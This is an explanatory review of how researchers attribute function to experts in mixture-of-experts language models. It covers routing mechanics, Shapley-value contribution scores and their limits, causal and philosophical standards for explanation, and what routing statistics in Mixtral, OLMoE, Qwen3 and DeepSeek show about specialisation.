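# What Attribution to Experts Explains in Mixture-of-Experts Models, and What It Leaves Unexplained

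## Background: mixture-of-experts models and two questions about an expert

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that holds many small networks, called experts, side by side in a layer and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Most very large language models now use this design because it saves computation. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe such a model as performing like a large network while needing only as much computation to run as a smaller one.

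The design also appeals to people who want to know how language models work, because an expert looks like a part with a specific function. One can ask both how much a part contributes and how it works. Researchers can now measure contribution even in large models. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored every expert in the model Mixtral on nine tasks. They write that such a score shows what each unit does but "does not elucidate how it does it".

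Experts that do very different things can get the same attribution score. Suppose a model fails at arithmetic once a researcher switches off one expert. That expert may add digits, or it may only detect that the text is a sum, while later layers do the adding. It may also keep some quantity in a range that every later layer depends on, a role that has little to do with arithmetic.

Contribution means the difference in a measured result when a component is removed or restored in a stated way. Unit-level attribution is any method that gives each component a score for its role in an output or a result. Mechanism means the parts and operations by which a component turns its input into its output and later components use that output.

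### How the layer works

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It first replaces each token of the text with a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Mixtral). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is just the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

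After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Within a layer, attention first moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up something from an earlier noun. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. An ordinary, or dense, model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with several feed-forward networks and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

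The router is a small thing, a matrix $W_r$ with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector $x$ gives one score per expert:

$$s = W_r x$$

An expert's score is high when $x$ points in the direction of that expert's row. The router keeps the $k$ highest scores (top-k selection) and converts them by softmax into routing weights $g_i$. Every other expert gets a weight of zero and does not run. If $E_i(x)$ is the vector that expert $i$ computes from $x$, the output of the layer is

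$$y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$$

and the model adds $y$ to the residual stream.

Training adjusts the router and experts together to improve prediction, usually with an extra penalty for uneven use, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that without such a measure, models tend to rely on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. The penalty pushes tokens towards underused experts whether or not those experts suit them. The word "expert" therefore suggests a specialisation that the design does not guarantee, and researchers have to look for any division of labour in the trained model.

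### One token through a four-expert layer

In this toy example, a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router selects two of them. The residual stream has only two numbers, and the token arrives with $x = (2, 1)$. The example skips the rescaling that real models apply to the vector before each layer uses it. The router rows and expert outputs below are invented, and the other values are calculated from them and $x$.

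| Expert | Router row | Score | Routing weight | Expert output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.27 | (1, 3) | (0.27, 0.81) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | does not run | none |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | (0.1, −0.2) | (0.07, −0.15) |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | does not run | none |

C and A have the highest scores, 3 and 2. Softmax over these scores gives 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is the sum of the last column, $y = (0.34, 0.66)$. Adding this to the residual stream gives $(2.34, 1.66)$.

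Expert C has nearly three times the routing weight of expert A, but the vector it adds is about a fifth as long as A's. C therefore ranks above A by routing weight but below it by the length of the vector added.

The example follows Mixtral's rule, which applies softmax only to the selected scores, so a token's weights always sum to 1. OLMoE, another open model, applies softmax to all the scores and then selects. With the numbers above, OLMoE's rule would give C a weight of 0.66 and A a weight of 0.24. The remaining 0.10 would go to B and D, which don't run. A routing weight in Mixtral shows only how the selected experts share the output, while one in OLMoE also depends on the scores of the experts that were not selected, so weights from the two models are not directly comparable.

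An expert can also be removed in more than one way. If a researcher sets A's output to zero and changes nothing else, the layer is left with only C's small vector. If the researcher bars A and lets the router select again, B runs in its place with a weight of 0.12, and C's weight rises to 0.88. The two methods can give different results, so the definition of contribution requires researchers to state how they removed the expert.

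### The models that recur

Most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, and three of them come up again and again. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, introduced Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, released OLMoE-1B-7B together with its training data and intermediate checkpoints, which makes it a favourite for research. Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from Alibaba. The Qwen Team (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describes its layers and experts, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives its exact parameter counts. (Parameters are the numbers that training sets; the active ones are those that take part in processing a single token.)

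| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Experts in all | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than the 56 billion parameters that its name suggests and some papers quote, because only the feed-forward networks come in eight copies. Papers often number layers and experts from zero. Mixtral's layers then run from 0 to 31, and "layer 1" is the second layer.

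Because these models differ in the size and number of their experts, a result about a Mixtral expert is good evidence about Mixtral but only a hypothesis about other models. Mixtral has a few large experts, each with 14,336 neurons (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*), while OLMoE's experts have 1,024. The router can choose from 28 pairs of experts in a Mixtral layer and from more than four billion sets of eight in an OLMoE layer. Removing one Mixtral expert takes away an eighth of a layer's feed-forward capacity. Removing one from Qwen3-30B-A3B takes away less than a hundredth, and the many remaining experts might compensate. Mixtral is also the oldest of the three, and newer designs have moved towards more and smaller experts.

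### Five questions about an expert

"What does this expert do?" runs together at least five questions, and some papers that seem to disagree about experts have answered different ones.

*When does the expert run?* This question takes the least work to answer. A researcher feeds text through the model and counts the router's selections. The counts are exact, but they cover only selection. Herbst and colleagues warn that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, since the expert may output a vector close to zero. Expert C in the toy layer comes close to doing this.

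*How much difference does it make?* Counting cannot settle this, because it asks what would happen without the expert. The researcher has to run the model both ways. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, do so one token at a time. They take the model's loss, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that in fact comes next, and compute

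$$\Delta L_i = L^{(-i)} - L$$

with expert $i$'s output set to zero in the first term. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 when intact and 0.4 without the expert, the difference is 0.22. Dixit and colleagues measure success on whole tasks instead, and average over many combinations of removed experts. Frequency of use is a poor stand-in for either measurement. Engmann and colleagues tried four summary statistics, frequency among them, on three models with 60 or more experts per layer, and none reliably predicted which removal would hurt a given token more. They did not test Mixtral, where the answer might differ.

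*What does it add to the residual stream?* The answer is a vector, $g_i E_i(x)$, with a length and a direction. Engmann and colleagues record the length, under the name "gap norm", as the distance between the layer's output with the expert and without it:

$$\delta_i = \lVert y - y^{(-i)} \rVert$$

Setting one expert to zero doesn't change the other terms of the sum, so this distance is exactly the length of $g_i E_i(x)$, which is 0.85 for A and 0.16 for C. A long vector may still make little difference, because later layers may not use it or may cancel it. In OLMoE, removing one expert moves the residual stream about forty times further in the last layer than in the first. Among the layers Engmann and colleagues tested, removing an expert from the last layer also harms prediction most. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older relative of Qwen3, the displacement grows in a comparable way, but the harm to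 prediction is not concentrated in the last layer.

A researcher can answer all of these questions without looking inside the expert, by knowing when it ran, what vector it output and how the model behaved without it. The remaining questions are about how the expert computes that vector from its input.

*Why did the router choose it?* The expert's score was among the highest, but a useful answer also identifies what in $x$ made the score high: the token itself, its place in the sentence, the subject of the text, or some mixture. Ideally, it also explains how earlier layers put that information there. This doesn't require examining the expert's internals, since the router computes its scores before any expert runs, but it does require interpreting the residual stream, whose numbers have no labels.

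*How do its weights compute its output?* Each expert is a network with three weight matrices and, depending on the model, hundreds or thousands of neurons. A full answer would identify which neurons matter for a given input, what in $x$ each one responds to, what each one adds to the output, and how later layers use that output.

Attributing a layer's output to smaller units does not by itself explain the mechanism. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write a layer's output as a sum over single neurons, where each term is the expert's routing weight, times the neuron's activation, times a fixed output direction. From this they calculate how much every neuron adds on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code. These scores are more detailed than scores for whole experts, but they measure only how much a neuron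 adds, not what it detects or why the model needs it.

### Feature, circuit and polysemantic

Much of the vocabulary for studying mechanism goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined InceptionV1, a network that recognises images. A feature, in their sense, is a direction in a network's activations (a weighted combination of neurons) that stands for one recognisable property of the input, such as a curve at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identified computation. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers, and they could read the procedure from the connecting weights. A complete answer to the question about an expert's weights would be an account of this kind.

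The main obstacle is that many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to some subtle feature they share. Such neurons make circuits hard to read because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

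Experts can be polysemantic, as neurons can, but one does not imply the other. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and they propose interpreting the whole expert as a unit. Lasy and colleagues sorted the features that best predict an expert's selection into groups by meaning. If an expert had only one subject, all its features would be in one group. In the two models they studied, an expert's twenty best predictors fell into about eleven groups on average, compared with between sixteen and seventeen expected by chance. These experts therefore show some coherence, but each covers much more than a single subject. A contribution score for such an expert adds together its effects in several unrelated functions, and depends on which of those functions the test required.

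## Theory: what a contribution score settles and what it leaves open

Dixit and colleagues scored Mixtral's experts using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. These values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a language model, the members are the experts and the earnings are the model's score on a test.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

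Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ experts, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the experts in the set $S$ run and the researcher has removed the rest. Then $v(N)$ is the score of the intact model and $v(\varnothing)$ the score with no experts at all. Suppose the researcher starts with none and puts them back one at a time. Each expert changes the score by some amount when it joins, and the amount depends on which experts are already there. An expert's Shapley value is its average change over all $n!$ orders of joining:

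$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the experts in $S$ come before expert $i$.

Four axioms single out this formula. Efficiency requires the values to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so that they divide the whole score with nothing left over. Symmetry gives equal values to two experts that make the same difference to every combination of the others. The dummy-player axiom gives zero to an expert that never changes the score. Additivity concerns tests made of parts: if the score on a mixed test is the score on addition plus the score on subtraction, then an expert's value on the mixed test is the sum of its values on the two. No other rule satisfies all four. (Shapley's own list, which appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, packs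 the same content into three.)

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely even if they hold only for the game in question, its subgames, and the games formed by adding and subtracting these. The uniqueness theorem is therefore relevant to a researcher who has a single model. A subgame of that model is the same model with some experts permanently removed, which the researcher can run.

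The theorem shows that only one way of dividing the score satisfies these axioms, but not that dividing the score is right. Every position in the order is equally likely, so on average half of the other experts are missing when an expert joins. A Shapley value therefore averages over many damaged models, most of them far from the one people use. Mixtral's 256 experts have 256! orders, of which Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000. A dummy always gets zero, but an expert with a value of zero may not be a dummy. It could add half a point when its only partner is absent and take away half a point when the partner is present, which averages to zero.

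### Two experts that share a task

Now suppose a task depends on two experts, P and Q. The model scores 1 with both and 0 with neither. Its score with only one depends on how their contributions combine.

| How they share the work | Score with P alone | Score with Q alone | Shapley value of each | Cost of removing one from the full model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
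| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | +1 |

In the backup case, either expert can do the whole task. In the additive case, each expert does half, as when P handles the additions and Q handles the subtractions on a test with equal numbers of both. In the joint case, neither expert achieves anything alone. P might prepare the digits in an early layer and Q might add them in a later one.

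There are only two orders of joining. If P joins first, it adds $v(P)$, and if it joins second, it adds $1 - v(Q)$, so

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(P) + 1 - v(Q)\bigr]$$

In every row $v(P)$ equals $v(Q)$, so the two cancel and leave 1/2. The symmetry axiom makes the two experts' scores equal and the efficiency axiom makes them add up to 1, so any other method that satisfies both axioms would also give each expert 1/2. More sampling or a longer test would not change these scores.

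Removing one expert from the full model does distinguish the three cases, and it is the experiment that needs the least compute, but the results can mislead. In the backup case, removing either expert alone leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters, although removing both loses the whole score. In the joint case, removing either expert loses the whole score, so the two losses add up to twice that score. Someone who wants to shrink the model can delete either one of two backup experts but neither of a joint pair, even though the Shapley values are the same for both pairs.

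Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions do not show whether two units overlap in function, and they leave the analysis of pairs to future work.

### What interaction indices recover

The last column of the table is the interaction,

$$\Delta_{PQ} = v(\{P,Q\}) - v(\{P\}) - v(\{Q\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between P and Q is what P adds when Q is present, minus what P adds when Q is absent. It is negative for experts that back each other up and positive for experts that need each other. With two experts and $v(\varnothing) = 0$, the Shapley values alone are not enough to work out the result of every possible removal, but the Shapley values and the interaction together are. The two Shapley values sum to $v(\{P,Q\})$, their difference is $v(\{P\}) - v(\{Q\})$, and the interaction then fixes $v(\{P\}) + v(\{Q\})$, which lets a researcher solve for $v(\{P\})$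 and $v(\{Q\})$ separately.

With more experts, the interaction between two of them depends on which others are present, and one has to average again. Michel Grabisch defined an index of this kind for groups of any size in 1997, and *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) notes that for a group of one it equals the Shapley value. For a pair it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

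where $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ is the interaction of $i$ and $j$ when the experts in $T$ are also running.

This average can hide as much as the earlier one. Suppose a model scores 1 when at least two of three experts are present and 0 otherwise. When the third expert is absent, a score of 1 requires both of the others, and their interaction is +1. When it is present, either of the others is enough, and their interaction is −1. The index for every pair is therefore 0, and each expert's Shapley value is 1/3. Three experts that each contribute a third of the score independently have the same Shapley values and pair indices. Only the three-way interaction distinguishes the two cases, because it is −2 in the first and 0 in the second.

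A researcher could extend the scores to groups of every size. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, recall that any function $v$ can be written as a weighted sum with one weight per group, so a full set of weights reproduces $v$ exactly. But Mixtral's 256 experts form 32,640 pairs, about 2.8 million triples and roughly $10^{77}$ groups in all, so any practical study has to stop at small groups and hope that the larger ones add little.

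Scoring groups of experts also requires choosing an index. Tsai and colleagues explain that the four axioms, when naturally extended to groups, no longer determine a single index, so researchers have added further requirements. Grabisch's index does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the model's total. In the joint case it assigns 1/2 to P, 1/2 to Q and 1 to the pair, a total of 2 for a model that scores 1. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps the total correct and excludes joint effects from the terms for single experts. Faith-Shap also keeps the total correct, but its scores are the ones that best predict $v$ across all combinations.

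These choices matter even in the example of three experts where any two suffice. Restricted to single experts and pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to each expert and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives 1/3 to each expert and 0 to each pair. Both results are correct under their definitions. A claim that two experts "interact strongly" therefore means little until the researcher states which index produced it and how large the groups were.

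### The same scores from a table and from a rule

Every number so far depends only on $v$, the model's score with whole experts present or absent. Two experts can have the same effect on $v$ in every combination of experts and still work differently inside.

Suppose an expert has to add two single digits, $a$ and $b$. Its input vector encodes the digits, and its output should be the vector $u_{a+b}$, which later layers turn into the written answer. For simplicity, assume each neuron is either on or off.

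One version of this expert uses a stored table of 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. The neuron for 3 and 4 is on only when the first digit is 3 and the second is 4, and it adds $u_7$ to the output. Exactly one neuron is on for any input.

Another version uses a rule and needs only 19 neurons. One is always on and adds $u_0$. The others carry the numbers 1 to 18, and neuron $k$ is on whenever $a+b$ is at least $k$, in which case it adds $u_k - u_{k-1}$. For 3 + 4, neurons 1 to 7 are on, and the output is

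$$u_0 + (u_1 - u_0) + (u_2 - u_1) + \dots + (u_7 - u_6) = u_7$$

because all the other terms cancel.

The two experts output the same vector for all 100 pairs of digits. If a researcher puts either one into the same model and removes it, alone or with any other experts, the score on these sums is the same. The Shapley values are therefore the same, as are the interactions among groups of every size. The length of the vector that the expert adds is also the same, and copying the expert's output from one run into another has the same effect for both. Even with the scores from all $10^{77}$ possible removals, the researcher could not tell which expert was in the model.

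Switching off single neurons does distinguish the table expert from the rule expert. Without its neuron for 3 and 4, the table expert fails at 3 + 4 but still gets the other 99 sums right, including 4 + 3. Without neuron 7, the rule expert gives 6 for all eight pairs that add up to 7, and its output is distorted for the 64 pairs with larger totals. A researcher could also give each expert an input that no pair of digits produces, such as an equal mixture of 2 and 4 as the first digit and 4 as the second. The rule expert outputs $u_7$, because the mixture averages 3 and the total is still 7. The table expert outputs zero, because the input doesn't fully match any neuron's pair.

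The difference matters when an engineer wants to fix one wrong sum. The engineer can correct a single neuron of the table expert without side effects, but a similar edit to the rule expert would change dozens of other sums.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that a given kind of test cannot separate. Its example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will not tell them apart, but a magnet will. Similarly, the table and the rule are in the same class for someone who can only remove whole experts, but removing single neurons separates them. Finer tests also leave some hypotheses unseparated, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so even when someone has traced a mechanism, others may fit the same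 results.

### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues build their argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions. The lowest level, association, concerns which things occur together. The next, intervention, concerns what happens, usually on average, when someone changes something. The highest, the counterfactual, concerns how a particular past case would have gone if something had been different.

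An associational question about an expert and arithmetic is whether the expert runs more often on sums than on other text. An interventional question is whether removing the expert lowers the model's accuracy on a set of sums. A counterfactual question is whether the model would have failed without the expert on one particular prompt that it answered correctly.

Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. For example, an expert may run on every sum because an earlier component both computes the answer and causes the router to select that expert. The expert's activity then correlates with correct answers without contributing to them. Engmann and colleagues place their own result at this boundary between association and intervention, since the routing statistics they tested did not predict the effects of removal. Joshi and colleagues worry more about the boundary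 between intervention and counterfactual.

Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps: inferring what determined the observed case, making the change, and working out the consequences with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual experiments on language models carry out only the second step. These experiments lack a structural model, an account of which variables depend on which, that would specify what to hold fixed.

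This seems too strict for a question about a single expert. A language model with fixed weights repeats the same calculation whenever it receives the same prompt, apart from any random choice of the next token. The network itself can therefore serve as the structural model. A researcher can run the prompt again with one expert off, as Engmann and colleagues do for single tokens, whereas a medical researcher cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment under identical conditions.

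Researchers who remove an expert from a mixture-of-experts model still need to state what they hold fixed. If they remove an expert from layer 5, the router in layer 6 receives a different vector and may select different experts. Letting that router select again answers a different counterfactual question from forcing it to keep its original selection. Rerunning the model also cannot answer questions about variables that nobody has located, such as what the model would have written if it had not recognised the text as a sum.

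Moving up Pearl's levels does not distinguish the table from the rule, because removing either expert has the same effect on every prompt, and the two therefore agree on every counterfactual about whole experts. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate failing, an identification gap, in which the evidence is of the right kind for the question but fits more than one answer. A researcher may therefore need a finer intervention rather than a higher level.

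The same gap affects restoration, in which a researcher copies a component's output from an intact run into a corrupted one. If the right answer returns, that output was sufficient to change the result in that setting. This does not show that the model needs the component, since another could have done as well. In the backup case, restoring P would fully recover the right answer, even though removing P from the full model leaves the answer unchanged.

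Joshi and colleagues conclude that researchers should state the exact quantity they want to measure, the interventions they used, and the alternatives that these interventions leave open. Instead of writing "this expert does addition", a researcher might report how many points accuracy on thirty particular sums drops when the expert's output is set to zero and later routers are free to choose again. The researcher would also state that the expert might work by a table or by a rule.

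They ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models to see how often the wording was stronger than the evidence. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used language that readers could take as stronger than the method supports. Typically, a paper changed activations, measured the effect, and then claimed that a component "encodes" something or that it had found "the circuit". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for applied work.

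These figures concern wording, and a paper with overstated claims may still have sound results. Language models did the labelling, and their agreement on the gap between claim and method was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The scheme also counts "encodes" as a claim at the highest level even when an author uses it loosely. When Joshi and colleagues excluded cases that rested only on such conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47 per cent.

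### When a score counts as an explanation

Even when a researcher has measured an expert's contribution correctly and claims no more than the experiment supports, philosophers of science disagree about whether the measurement by itself explains anything.

James Woodward considers the possibility of intervention and manipulation essential to causation and explanation, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the underlying idea, that changing a cause is a way of changing its effect, through Woodward and Pearl. In this tradition, explaining something means answering questions about what would have been different if something else had been different.

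The best argument for this view comes from medicine. A doctor who knows from trials that penicillin cures a kind of pneumonia can explain why a patient recovered, even if nobody yet knows how the drug works. In the same way, someone who knows that a model fails at sums without a certain expert can explain part of its success. Explanations get deeper as they answer more questions of this kind, such as what happens when neuron 7 is off, so there is no sharp line between contribution and mechanism.

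Researchers can answer very few of these questions by removing an expert. The result can be the same whether the expert adds or only keeps a quantity in the range that later layers need. Woodward's defenders can reply that the researcher should make a more specific change, such as replacing the expert's output for 3 + 4 with its output for 3 + 5. If the model then outputs 8, its answer depends on what the expert supplies, not just on the expert's presence. An expert that only keeps a quantity in range would fail this test, but the table and the rule would both pass.

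On Woodward's account, a researcher may say that the model gets these sums right because this expert runs, provided the removal method and the set of sums are clear. To say that the expert adds by a rule, the researcher would need to intervene on its neurons.

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, expect more of an explanation. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most cited definitions. In their example of chemical transmission between nerve cells, one cell releases molecules, which travel to the next cell, bind to its receptors and change its electrical charge. If nobody can specify the activity that leads from one stage to the next, the explanation has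 a gap.

They also mention penicillin, but draw the opposite lesson from it. They write that the pneumonia disappears because of what the penicillin does, not because of the penicillin itself. They call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its parts, properties, inputs, outputs and changes of state. A contribution score describes even less, since it gives only the effect of a part's absence on the final result.

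The best argument for describing activities is that knowing them lets us predict the effects of interventions nobody has tried. A biologist who knows the mechanism of protein synthesis can work out that if one base in a strand of DNA were different and the cell made protein as usual, the resulting protein might bind more tightly. Likewise, someone who knows that neuron 7 is on for totals of at least 7 can list in advance the 72 sums that removing it will disturb, which no contribution score for the whole expert would allow.

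Neural networks pose a problem for this view, because an unbroken chain of steps is not enough to explain them. The file of weights specifies every multiplication from input to output, but few people would accept a list of billions of multiplications as an explanation of how the model adds. An explanation also has to describe parts whose activities a person can recognise, such as a neuron that is on when the total is at least 7.

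Machamer and colleagues limit their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology, and they do not hold that all explanations describe mechanisms. By their standard, a contribution score supports the claim that an expert takes part in some mechanism for arithmetic. Supporting the claim that the expert adds by a rule would require tracing the steps from the digits to the answer.

Robert Cummins's functional analysis, from a 1975 paper, lies between these views. Cummins explains what a system can do by breaking that capacity into simpler ones and showing how they combine, without describing how each simpler one is physically carried out. The capacity to answer sums might break down into reading the digits, adding them and writing the result. The table expert and the rule expert have the same role in this analysis.

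Electronics supports Cummins's approach, since an engineer can understand a radio from a diagram of its amplifiers and filters without knowing the physics of each component. Functional analysis also assigns different roles to an expert that adds and one that keeps a quantity in range, even when their removal scores are equal. A researcher who follows Cummins may say that an expert supplies the sum that later layers write out. That claim requires evidence about what the expert receives and how later layers use its output, but not about how its weights produce that output.

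The weakness of Cummins's approach is that several analyses may fit the same capacity, and a neat division into reading, adding and writing may not match any division in the model. One way to check is to break the expert's own capacity down further, into either 100 recognitions of a pair or 18 comparisons with a total, and look for neurons that do these things. The approach then requires much the same evidence as Machamer and colleagues call for.

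These standards lead to different verdicts on actual claims. Dixit and colleagues found that Mixtral's early layers contribute to every kind of task they tested, "likely because they handle general-purpose processing shared by most tasks". Woodward could accept the finding as a partial explanation of the model's success, since removing those experts makes it do worse. Cummins would want to know what these layers supply to the later ones, because "general-purpose processing" is a claim about a role. Machamer and colleagues would also ask which parts of the experts do the processing, and by what steps.

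## Observation: what routing statistics show about experts

The easiest evidence to collect about an expert is a count of how often the router selects it, which researchers can sort by subject, token or position in the text. The developers of several open models published such counts but disagreed about what the experts specialise in.

### Subject or token

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialised in fields such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They compared the router's selections in the first, middle and last layers on several collections of text. To their surprise, the router sent scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers to the eight experts in nearly the same proportions. Only a set of computer-generated maths problems was distributed differently, and the difference was slight.

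Routing was more clearly related to syntax. The word "self" in Python code, the word "Question" in English and the indentation in code each often went to the same expert. Neighbouring tokens also shared an expert more often than chance. In layer 15, the router's top choice was the same for consecutive tokens 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random selection.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found a similar lack of subject specialisation in their own models and traced the router's choices to individual tokens. The token "ed" goes to the same few experts whatever word it ends. One expert receives "have", "has" and "had", and another receives "can", "will" and "would". Xue and colleagues called this context-independent specialisation. They also found some division between natural languages, with Japanese and Korean sharing an expert, but routing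 by token could produce this division because different languages mostly use different tokens.

One expert in the study did look like a specialist in mathematics and code. The tokens it received most included the equals sign, the word "and" and the line break, which are more common in maths and code than elsewhere. An expert can look specialised in a subject just because it receives tokens that are common there. Suppose an expert receives every equals sign and nothing else. If equals signs make up 5 per cent of the tokens in a textbook and 0.05 per cent in a novel, the expert runs a hundred times as often on the textbook, even though the routing depends only on the token. To tell whether routing depends on the subject or only on the token, a researcher has to compare how the same token is routed in different subjects.

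Muennighoff and colleagues reported specialisation by subject in OLMoE. They measured the proportion of a domain's tokens that go to a given expert, which would be 12.5 per cent if the router selected at random. One expert in the first layer receives nearly every token from arXiv papers, while general web text is spread much more evenly across experts. In Mixtral, they found proportions close to chance for every domain, as Jiang and colleagues had.

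Counts by token show that OLMoE's routing resembles OpenMoE's. In layer 7, one expert is the router's top choice for every "Sunday", "Thursday" and "Christmas", another for most occurrences of "daughter" and "father", and another for many place names. An expert that receives units such as "GHz" helps to explain why scientific papers and computer code share experts in that layer. In later layers, the selection depends more on the predicted next token than on the input token, so counting by input token alone leaves out part of the pattern.

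Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what the researchers counted, since subjects differ in vocabulary. The rest probably comes from how developers trained the models. Xue and colleagues found token-based routing in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. They suspect, as do Muennighoff and colleagues, that Mistral AI "upcycled" Mixtral by copying the feed-forward network of a trained dense model into every expert and then training further. The experts would then have started out identical and might never have diverged much.

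Mistral AI has not disclosed how it initialized Mixtral's experts, but their weights support the suspicion that they began as copies of the feed-forward network in Mistral 7B, the company's earlier dense model. Lo and colleagues compared the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Mixtral's experts have a similarity of about 0.6 to Mistral 7B's feed-forward network and mostly 0.2 to 0.4 to each other. If copies had drifted independently from a common original, their similarity to each other would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is within that range. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, whose developers trained them from scratch, the similarities between experts are close to zero.

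Routing also settles early in training. After 1 per cent of OLMoE's training, up to about 60 per cent of the experts selected for a token matched the finished model's selections. Xue and colleagues saw almost no change in routing between their checkpoints, even after sharply reducing the proportion of code in the training data. This fits token-based routing, because a model can distinguish tokens long before it can distinguish subjects.

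Context still has some influence, at least in a much larger model. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 pairs of sentences that used the same word in either the same sense or different senses. The two occurrences of the word shared significantly more experts when the sense was the same. A router that used only the token would produce the same overlap in both cases. As for why the router responds to meaning, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes routing to the geometry of the model's internal vectors.

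As evidence that their experts specialise, DeepSeek's developers measured how the loss changed when they disabled some of them, instead of counting which subjects each expert handled. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) describes a small model in which one shared expert runs on every token and the router selects seven of 63 others. The developers barred the highest-scoring experts for each token and let the router select from the rest. As they barred more experts, the loss rose faster than in a comparison model of an older design that had started with the same loss. Replacing the shared expert with one more routed expert raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. By "specialised" the developers mean that other experts cannot fill in, which could be true of an expert that handles only commas.

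### Experts that every subject shares

If subjects barely affect routing, some experts should rank highly in all of them. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such experts using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains and averaged the routing weights within each domain. They then selected the experts that ranked near the top in more than 80 per cent of domains, and kept those with the best combination of high and stable rank.

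In the layers reported in detail, the selected group of experts, called a standing committee, had between two and five members. These committees received 30 to 44 per cent of the total routing weight in OLMoE, 51 to 67 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and up to 70.5 per cent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite already has two shared experts, which DeepSeek added so that the routed experts could specialise.

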